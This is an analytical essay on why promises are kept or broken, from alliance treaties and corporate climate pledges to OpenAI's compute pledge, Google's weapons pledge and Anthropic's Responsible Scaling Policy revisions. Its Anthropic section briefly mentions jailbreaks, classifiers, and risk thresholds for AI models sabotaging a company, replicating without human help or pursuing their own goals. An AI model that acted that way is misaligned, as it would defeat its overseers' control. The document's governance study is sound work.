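Even when researchers read the treaty terms closely, they find that about a quarter of alliance promises were broken before 1945. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, tried to explain those failures using treaties from 1816 to 1944. Forming an alliance requires sacrifices, so leaders should rarely sign one they expect to break. A breach therefore suggests that something has changed since the signing, or that the government loses little by breaking promises.

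The evidence supported both explanations. Governments were more likely to break a treaty when the power of the states involved, or the way a member made its policy, had changed since they signed it. A country that has grown much stronger may no longer need its ally, while one that has weakened may no longer be able to fight. A new regime may not share the aims for which its predecessor signed. Russia is a well-known example of a new regime breaking a treaty, although it left a war in progress instead of refusing to join one. The tsar's government promised Britain and France in September 1914 that it would not make a separate peace, but the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 and made one the following March.

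Leeds also found that major powers and non-democracies broke more treaties, and argued that both lose less by doing so. A major power can manage with fewer allies, and an autocrat faces no election where voters could punish a broken promise.

Other scholars dispute the finding about democracies. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch accept that democracies have longer-lasting alliances but explain this differently. If democracies find it harder to convince others that they will act, they gain more from written promises but may still be less likely to keep them. Nieman and Gibler later found that democracies were no more reliable than other states after accounting for the strategic environment, and that states in riskier surroundings broke more promises. These objections concern the type of government and don't challenge the finding that promises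 fail when circumstances have changed since the signing.

### Promises that never face a test

All these rates come from wars, and the alliances involved in wars are not a random sample. A government planning an attack will prefer a victim whose allies are likely to stay at home. If a promise is credible enough to deter every attack, it is never counted.

Wartime records can make alliances look less reliable than they are if attackers tend to avoid the reliable ones. Suppose members of 100 alliances would keep their promise 90% of the time, and members of another 100 only 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Potential attackers can roughly tell the two groups apart, and they attack 10 of the reliable alliances and 50 of the unreliable ones. Allies come to the victim's aid in 9 of the first group and 15 of the second. A researcher who looked only at these wars would find 24 promises kept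 out of 60, or 40%, and would underestimate the average reliability of all 200 alliances by 20 points.

If the reliable alliances deterred attacks better, so that attackers tested only 2 of them, the observed rate would fall to about 32% even though no government had become less faithful. Something like this may have happened after 1945. Storm calculates that wars tested 53% of the defence alliances in force between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those in force between 1945 and 2003. For the United States the figure was 5 out of 19. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann note that major powers seldom appear in their data and suggest that nuclear weapons might be the reason.

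Selection cannot explain the whole decline, though, because in the example the observed rate would not fall below 30% even if nobody ever attacked a reliable alliance. A rate of 14% therefore means that governments seldom fought for allies who were attacked, at least by the study's definition of fighting. The rate is weak evidence about alliances that nobody attacked, such as NATO.

The attackers who go ahead are also unusual. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, showed that once a crisis has begun, threats tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. An aggressor that challenges a state with strong and willing allies has already taken those allies into account, so it is probably determined enough to risk war. When a strong alliance promise is tested, the test therefore tends to be severe. The same argument applies to any set of cases that result from the choices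 of people who also influence the outcomes.

The count also misses some weak promises because the threatened state gives way before a war starts. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, modelled crises between an alliance and an opponent. They found that the signs of unreliability that provoke a dispute also encourage the threatened state to make concessions instead of risking war. France had promised in 1925 to help Czechoslovakia against a German attack. At Munich in September 1938 it agreed with Britain and Italy that Germany should have the Czech borderlands, and the Czech government gave way. Because there was no war, one of the century's best-known alliance failures is not counted. If 30 of the 50 unreliable alliances in the example made concessions before any fighting, allies would keep 15 promises in the remaining 30 wars. The observed rate would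 rise from 40% to 50%, again without governments becoming any more faithful.

Governments can also leave an alliance before anyone tests it. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, after giving a year's notice, so a later attack on Taiwan could not have tested the treaty. If leaders tend to drop the promises they no longer mean to keep, those that remain will look more reliable.

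Selection also happens when governments sign treaties. Leeds argues that leaders seldom sign promises they expect to break, which implies that the treaties in force are the easier ones to keep. Democracies in particular tend to write conditions into their defence promises, so that the obligation applies only where they are fairly sure they would want to fight. Storm notes that nearly all of America's bilateral defence treaties share the Taiwan treaty's vague wording, which commits the United States to no particular kind of help.

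A rate of 75% may accurately measure how often governments kept the promises they signed, but it does not show that signing caused them to fight. If 65% would have come to their neighbour's aid anyway, to protect a border or a trade route, the treaties changed what happened in only 10% of cases. The rate would also be a poor guide to harder promises that governments had so far declined to make. Anyone using these rates as a benchmark for promises about AI would have to allow for these limits, and for the credible promises that wars never tested.

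Researchers have looked for measures of alliance reliability that do not depend on a war. Storm describes work by Gaubatz, who used the duration of alliances, and by Kuo, who suggested measuring how united their members are. Duration is hard to interpret, since a treaty may last for decades because its members are loyal or because no enemy ever gave them a reason to leave. Kuo also found that alliances untested by war had more democratic members and more trade between them, which suggests that they differ from the tested ones in ways that matter.

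## Corporate pledges under profit pressure

A company that has promised to give up profitable business faces pressure to break that promise every time it reports its results, whereas an alliance can go for decades without being tested. A corporate pledge is also easier to abandon than a treaty, because the board that adopted it can usually drop it at the next meeting, with no notice period or parliamentary vote.

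### BP's plan to produce less oil

In August 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for oil, the British oil company BP announced that it would remake itself around cleaner energy. BP's *Form 6-K* (2020), a filing with the American securities regulator, set out a plan to cut oil and gas output by 40%, from the equivalent of 2.6 million barrels of oil a day in 2019 to about 1.5 million in 2030. Low-carbon investment would rise tenfold, to around $5 billion a year, and BP would not explore in countries where it did not already produce.

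BP's wording was softer than the headlines. The company "expected" output to fall by 40%, but it made a "commitment" to return at least 60% of its surplus cash to shareholders once it had reduced its debts. It also classed the output cut as a forward-looking statement, a legal category that protects companies listed in America from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up energy prices, and BP made an underlying profit of $28 billion that year. Fortune (2023) reported that governments were now asking oil companies to produce more, after years of criticism over climate change. In its strategy update of 7 February, BP (2023) reduced its planned production cut to about 25%. It planned to invest up to $8 billion more by 2030 in oil and gas, and up to the same amount in what it called its transition businesses, including electric car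 charging and roadside shops. Bernard Looney, the chief executive, said the world wanted energy that was secure and affordable as well as lower in carbon.

BP had also raised the oil price it used for planning from $60 a barrel to $70. It expected the extra oil and gas projects to add $3–4 billion to its 2030 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. This figure is a rough estimate of what BP would have given up by keeping its original plan. BP had not agreed to pay any penalty for changing the plan.

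Prices then fell, and BP's profit after tax dropped from $15.2 billion in 2023 to $381 million in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Its shares had done worse than Shell's and Exxon's, and Elliott Investment Management, an American fund known for pressing companies to change course, built a stake of about 5%. Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025) described the new strategy of 26 February as an attempt to raise earnings and restore investors' confidence.

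BP would spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas. Spending on the transition businesses would fall to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a year, more than $5 billion below BP's earlier guidance. In a footnote to *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP retired every aim and target first announced on 4 August 2020. E&E News' *BP embraces oil and gas, snubs renewables in corporate reset* quoted Murray Auchincloss, who had succeeded Looney, as saying that BP's optimism about a fast energy transition had been "misplaced" and that "we went too far, too fast".

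| Date of plan | Output planned for 2030, barrels a day | Compared with 2019 | BP's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 million | 40% lower | Energy markets were moving to low carbon |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 million | 25% lower | Customers needed secure and affordable energy |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 million | 4% to 12% lower | Cash flow and returns to shareholders |

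BP amended its plan in 2023, when oil was making record profits, and abandoned it in 2025, after profits had collapsed. It is hard to name the conditions in which BP would have kept to the plan. Unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied up because he expected to be tempted, BP seems to have expected the temptation to fade as customers bought less oil. Helge Lund, BP's chair in 2020 and 2025, had called the original strategy right for shareholders as well as for society. Once the forecast of falling demand failed, the plan had little else to support it.

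One of BP's climate aims survived in a stronger form than in 2020. BP originally aimed to cut the emissions from its own operations by 30–35% from their 2019 level by 2030. It raised this goal to 50% in 2022 and loosened it to 45–50% in 2025, by which time it had cut these emissions by about 38%. They come from running platforms and refineries, so BP can reduce them without selling less oil. The four targets BP planned to use in setting bonuses until 2027 cover cash flow, debt, costs and returns.

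### The banks' joint promise

When one oil company cuts its output, rivals can increase theirs to make up the difference. Similarly, a coal company that one bank turns away can borrow from another. A joint pledge should help, because each member can expect its competitors to hold back too.

On 21 April 2021, 43 banks from 23 countries, with assets of $28.5 trillion, formed the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, according to UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021). By signing the commitment statement from the United Nations' finance initiative, UNEP FI (2021), members promised to bring their own emissions and those of their corporate borrowers to net zero by 2050, in line with a warming limit of 1.5°C. They also promised to set targets for 2030 or sooner in the most polluting industries and to report their progress every year.

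The statement included no penalty. Members had to follow the alliance's guidelines or explain why they had not. They also signed "with the expectation that governments will follow through on their own commitments" under the Paris climate agreement, which gave them an excuse if governments did not.

The six largest American banks left their climate finance group before they could use the United States' withdrawal from the Paris agreement as an excuse. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Wells Fargo, Citi, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley followed, and Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reported the departure of the last of the six on 7 January. Trump took office and withdrew the country from the agreement on 20 January.

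Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Exodus by Wall Street banks from climate group worries advocates* (2025) traced the pressure to Republican politicians, many of them state attorneys general. For two years they had warned that banks might be breaking competition law by belonging to the climate alliance, particularly if membership reduced lending to fossil fuel companies. None of the departing banks gave this as a reason for leaving. But the warning exposed a weakness of joint pledges between competitors, who have to act together to avoid losing business to one another even though competition law restricts such cooperation.

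The Net Zero Banking Alliance had already adjusted its rules several times to keep the big banks in. Five leading Canadian banks also left early in 2025, and in April the more than 120 remaining members voted to weaken the commitment. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reported that the guidelines, which had said banks "shall" set targets, now only recommended it. The temperature goal became well below 2°C, "striving for 1.5". The alliance's chair said the changes had 90% support and hoped they would attract more members. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending, left in protest on the day of the announcement.

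Despite the concession, HSBC left in July and Barclays in August. On 27 August the steering group asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with published guidelines that required no membership, UNEP FI (2025) announced. Members agreed, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported on 3 October that the alliance was ceasing operations immediately. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

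The closure of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance may have had little effect on lending, because the banks' commitments had barely changed it. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used official records of bank loans in Europe to compare banks that had made net-zero commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks did not reduce credit to the industries they had targeted or lend more to renewable energy projects. They could have influenced borrowers in other ways, but their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their verified emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. The data cover only Europe and the first years of commitments that run to 2050. However, they predate the departure of American banks from the alliance, so political pressure from Washington cannot explain the result.

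### When the 2020 targets fell due

BP and the banks drew attention partly because they were so prominent. To see what usually happens to corporate climate promises, Lu, Kim and Jiang followed 1,041 companies in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025). The companies had set emissions targets for 2020 and reported them to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data. The researchers looked for what each company later disclosed about the result.

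| Result | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 31% |

Finland's national airline, Finnair, promised in 2017 to cut the carbon intensity of its flights by 17% between 2013 and 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. By 2020 the airline no longer mentioned that goal in its financial statements and had announced two others, for 2025 and 2045.

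The researchers could estimate outcomes from emissions data for 117 of the 320 companies in this group, and found that 63% would have missed their targets. If that share applied to all 320, about 200 more companies would have failed, and the true failure rate would be about 28% instead of 8%. The 117 had all promised a fixed cut in total emissions, and companies with other kinds of target may have done better or worse. The pandemic also helped many of the companies that succeeded, because it reduced travel and industrial production in the year their targets fell due.

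Few of the 88 companies that reported a miss drew attention to it. The researchers found 78 of their sustainability reports for 2020. Only 26 acknowledged the miss, and 16 of those used words such as "missing" or "fail". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it. Journalists covered three of the misses, all at companies that had admitted them. On average, the researchers found no significant change in share prices, the number of shareholder proposals, the tone of press coverage or environmental ratings. New targets, by contrast, received wide coverage, and rating agencies treated them as good news.

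Because so few people noticed the misses, the study cannot show whether investors would have punished these companies had they known. The three misses that the media covered suggest that some would. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* identifies the companies as FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. After headlines about the first two, their share prices fell relative to the market, and both later received shareholder proposals on environmental matters. Share prices move for many reasons, so two declines are weak evidence. But if admitting a miss brings trouble that silence avoids, companies will tend to stay silent.

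### Enel's missed target

A sustainability-linked bond makes it harder for a company to hide a missed target. The company promises to meet a stated target by a set date, and the interest rate it pays investors rises if it fails. The Italian electricity company Enel issued the first such bond in 2019 and became the largest corporate borrower in the market.

One group of these bonds required Enel to cut the emissions from its power stations to 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2023. Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* reported that year that Enel was on course to miss the target because changes in European energy policy had delayed the closure of coal plants. Enel confirmed the miss in April 2024, and the interest rate on the bonds rose by 0.25 percentage points.

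The affected bonds were worth about $11 billion. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* put the extra interest at about €83 million in total, or roughly $27 million a year. Enel had also tied a €13.5 billion credit line to the same target. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that its rate would rise by 0.05 points, which would add about €7 million a year if Enel borrowed the whole amount. The total penalty on the bonds, spread over several years, was about 1.3% of Enel's 2023 ordinary net profit of about €6.5 billion.

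Enel blamed the energy crisis for missing its target. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* reports that the Italian and Spanish governments compelled power companies to run coal plants longer than planned after Russia invaded Ukraine. A shock like this is close to what a fiscal rule's escape clause would cover. The bonds had no such clause, so bondholders received the higher rate without anyone having to decide whether Enel's excuse was good enough. The article concludes that the company "has not even lost face".

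Enel promised its lenders that it would cut emissions or pay. It missed its emissions target and paid, which kept the promise to lenders but did nothing for the climate. In May 2023, Enel had already estimated that a miss would cost about €80 million over the life of the bonds, as S&P Global (2023) reported, and the eventual cost was almost exactly that.

The money also went to people who had reason to welcome the failure. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reported that the affected bonds rose an average of 0.59% relative to Enel's other bonds after the company confirmed the miss. Schelling's house buyer needed a third party who would collect the forfeit and could not be talked out of it. Bondholders fit that description well, but they have little reason to press a company to succeed because they are paid more if it fails.

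A penalty of this size seems unlikely to deter anyone. For comparison, Enel's $27 million a year would be less than 1% of what BP expected to earn in 2030 from its additional oil and gas projects. Companies may also pay less interest on these bonds to begin with. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* mentions investors who doubt that the terms justify the discount. If the label saved a company 0.1 percentage points of interest a year for eight years, and a missed target added 0.25 points in each of the last three, the company would save 0.8 points and pay back 0.75.

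The bond forced Enel to set a precise target, measure its performance against it and report the result to investors, while 320 companies in the study of 2020 targets stopped reporting. Missing the target did not drive lenders away. By July 2024 Enel had sold another $2 billion of sustainability-linked bonds, according to Hogan Lovells (2024), the law firm that advised it. Erik Bennike of the Danish pension fund PensionDanmark told IPE that a missed target was a proof of concept, but he worried that companies facing unrealistic targets might stop trying to meet them.

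### OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. It pledged to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over the next four years. Computing power is scarce at AI companies, and safety researchers compete for the same chips as the teams building the next product.

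Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

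The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. OpenAI had not said whether the team would get an equal share each year or most of it at the end. The 20% was also a share of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, so if that total grew tenfold in four years, the pledge would amount to 2% of the later total. When American senators asked about it in the summer of 2024, the company replied that it had always meant the 20% to cover safety work across the whole company over several years. On that reading, OpenAI could count other teams' work towards the total and had until 2027 to reach it.

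If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI abandoned its promise to the team and later reinterpreted it as a promise to itself. Outsiders could not check either version because the company did not publish how it divided its chips. The employees who were not getting the chips were best placed to notice, and some of them had left. The pledge was modest compared with AI companies' promises to pause training in some circumstances, since it left four-fifths of the computing power free for other uses.

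### Google's weapons pledge

Google promised not to build AI for weapons after protests by its staff. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google said it would not renew the contract. In June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke international norms.

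For a time the pledge cost Google business. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals it needed.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but rules out no category of product. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google in 2014.

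By the end of 2024, Google could no longer expect its main rivals to stay out of military work. OpenAI had dropped its own blanket ban on military uses that January, and Meta and Anthropic were also offering their models to American defence agencies. Google's employees had less power than in 2018, when staff protests led the company to give up its Maven contract. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

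Google abandoned its pledge openly, and anyone could compare the old text with the new. The principles did not require advance notice of changes, so employees who had joined or stayed because of the pledge learned of the change after the company had made it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security.

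## Anthropic's pledge to pause training, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, promised to stop training new models if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. This promise could have cost the company far more than Google's weapons pledge, which ruled out one kind of customer. Anthropic put the promise in a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, amended the policy three times over the next two years, and removed the promise on 24 February 2026.

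### What the 2023 policy promised

No company had published a safety framework before Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the opening of the May 2025 edition, the company called the original "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the one before. Some safeguards, such as filters on a model's answers, stop users from misusing it. Others protect the model's weights from thieves, who could run a stolen copy without the filters. If tests showed that a model had reached a capability threshold, such as the one for biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply the next level of safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it had to pause both development and deployment (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

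Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, intending to fill them in once it knew more about such models. A pause was most likely at those upper levels, where safeguards are hardest to build. Anthropic had therefore promised to meet its most demanding requirements before defining them.

The first version had a narrow escape clause, which Williams and Freund quote. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a malicious developer was racing ahead so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The policy had no enforcer, and Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside trustees who choose some of the company's directors.

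### The amendments of 2024 and early 2025

Anthropic first rewrote the policy in October 2024, as version 2.0. In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted to some small lapses in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

Version 2.0 allowed Anthropic up to six months between full rounds of tests instead of three, and dropped a fixed safety margin that the company had found it could not measure. A model's ability to survive and spread without human help now triggered further tests instead of ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

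It also widened the escape clause, which had previously required a rival to be on the brink of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and it would then press the US government to regulate. This condition was quite likely to be met in a competitive industry. The clause was in a footnote, and many people went on reading the pause as unconditional.

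In March 2025, version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. It also split the AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and the higher AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic dropped its promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. Both versions amended the policy before any threshold had forced the company to do anything.

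### The safeguards of May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign government from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all employees working for foreign governments, and to any other sophisticated insider. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

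Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was that many ordinary users might get weapons advice from an unguarded model. They were more likely to do this with a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, than with stolen weights, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic loosened the standard shortly before it would have applied. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic could have met the standard as it stood on 13 May.

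The promise otherwise held. Anthropic could no longer show that its model was safely below the biological weapons threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, though it had not established that the model was over the threshold. The most important safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's replies for dangerous material. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged the burden on its operations reasonable.

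Holden Karnofsky, who later led the drafting of version 3.0, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy. The work depended on many departments that had other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared requirement. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The episode is still the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, although it only tested the promise to add safeguards. Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so it never had to decide whether to stop training.

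### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) no longer includes the commitment to hold back models until the risks were acceptable. Anthropic published it the day it took effect, without a notice period like those in arms treaties. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

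| Capability threshold in version 3.0 | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams create new weapons far deadlier than past pandemics | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, but allowing for well-funded attackers |
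| Sabotage by AI systems with wide access inside a company | Report on the models' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Research stronger security, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the findings | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious employees and the models themselves |

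Several old requirements became recommendations. The old policy's ASL-4 security standard was meant to protect model weights from state-backed thieves. Its nearest equivalent, the fourth of five security levels defined by the American research institute RAND, now appears only in the column of recommendations for the industry. The new policy also dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold. Under the old policy, once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard it was already using.

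In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it will issue a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must state how much risk remains after safeguards and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its rivals are just as dangerous, the report must say what it knows about them and what it has done to encourage regulation, and the board and the trustees must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk.

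The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "ambitious, yet achievable" and not as hard commitments. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, by launching security research projects and finishing an internal report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that it completed another in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to match the jailbreak-finding of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. These are real improvements, but meeting goals that a company expected to reach when it chose them does not show that it would keep a promise that had become painful.

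### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 keeps a conditional form of the old promise. If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model past the AI research threshold, it will delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic will also try to match any better safeguard it could copy from a rival at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay to do so.

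These are matching clauses, but they work in the opposite direction from the one in the London naval treaty of 1930. The naval limits applied unless a country outside them built too many ships, whereas Anthropic's delay applies only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. Williams and Freund likewise write that the company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if others were careless, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will raise if others are careful.

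The appendix requires no delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless or secretive. Suppose two evenly matched companies each promised to be as careful as the other. If both were careful, they would have to stay that way, but if both were careless, neither would have to change.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped to build safeguards while competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* also quotes him from that interview, questioning making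 "unilateral commitments" when "competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument has some force, since one company's pause might reduce the overall risk very little. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and its 2024 escape clause allowed for them. Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which a cautious developer pauses while others rush on, "has not yet arisen".

Anthropic could have kept the promise and invoked the escape clause later. Williams and Freund think this would have tempted the company to claim that its models added little to the existing danger, even when they added a lot. Karnofsky wanted the change sooner because he thought the old requirements were already distorting Anthropic's work. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have meant an enormous security project or a pause. Peru's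 government also had a usable escape clause in 2020, but the clause was too strict for it, and it set its fiscal rule aside by other means. Critics could say that Anthropic's clause was already generous.

The thresholds had also proved hard to judge. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing does not show that the risk is high either, because knowing the facts is only part of making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study finishes. Schelling advised attaching commitments to visible deeds, but Anthropic had promised to act on a fact that its own scientists could not establish.

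Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to regulate all AI developers. By 2026 it had concluded that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that it could not meet the highest requirements alone. RAND calls its top security level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Some critics replied that some regulation did exist. Under the European Union's code of practice, for example, companies should proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, though each company makes that judgement itself.

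According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to build safeguards against state-backed attackers in that time without a pause or something close to one, which might last years. So Anthropic dropped the promise just as keeping it began to look burdensome. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. The promise had already brought many of its benefits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. By 2026 a pause would have brought Anthropic mostly drawbacks.

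### The dispute over what Anthropic had promised

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what they had been told about the old one. One recounted more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the old policy as a mast to which the company had tied itself. Semafor reported that a board member had also contrasted the new, more flexible approach with tying the company "to the mast". Other critics said that people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. They argued that if the leadership could rewrite the policy whenever it disliked the result, the company would only ever have paused when its leadership thought a pause wise.

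Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He replied that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim. The policies were meant to make companies prepare safeguards and to give legislators something to copy, and METR's early proposal had suggested an escape clause in case others raced ahead. He asked for specific examples of who had promised what to whom and said he had seen few. He also wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in the answer.

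The policy's wording supports the critics on version 1.0, whose escape clause covered little short of an imminent catastrophe. The wording from October 2024 onwards supports Karnofsky somewhat better. But seven months after widening the clause, Anthropic still opened its policy with the words "a public commitment not to train or deploy", so a reader could reasonably have believed that commitment.

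Williams and Freund published their assessment with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but the views are their own. Their first reaction was negative, but they became more positive as they studied the text. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent. They also criticise Anthropic for letting people think the promise was firmer than it was. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do to a commitment it would not follow.

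Critics raise two further objections that are hard to answer. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it could easily have made unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. The critics also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

### The thresholds when the promise changed, and since

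As of February 2026, Anthropic had not declared that any model had crossed a threshold requiring a safeguard it lacked. On 10 February it determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It abolished the threshold two weeks later.

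Anthropic amended its policy and abandoned its central promise, to pause training unilaterally. It followed its own procedure, explained its reasons, and dropped the promise before it had to break it. Google was also open about dropping its weapons pledge, and that still counts as abandonment. The delays that remain in the appendix apply mainly when Anthropic could wait without losing its position.

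Four smaller amendments followed by July, all described in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause in other circumstances. The current text adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the trustees request outside reviews and gave them the power to approve the reviewers.
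- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it if it can replace the rare world-class specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) narrowed the AI research threshold again and limited the complete Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously all staff with ordinary clearance could read them.

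The changes to the trustees' powers strengthened the policy. Restricting access to the full reports weakened it slightly, because employees are among the few people able to notice a broken promise, as the dispute over OpenAI's computing power showed. Anthropic's public statement that it might pause commits it to very little.

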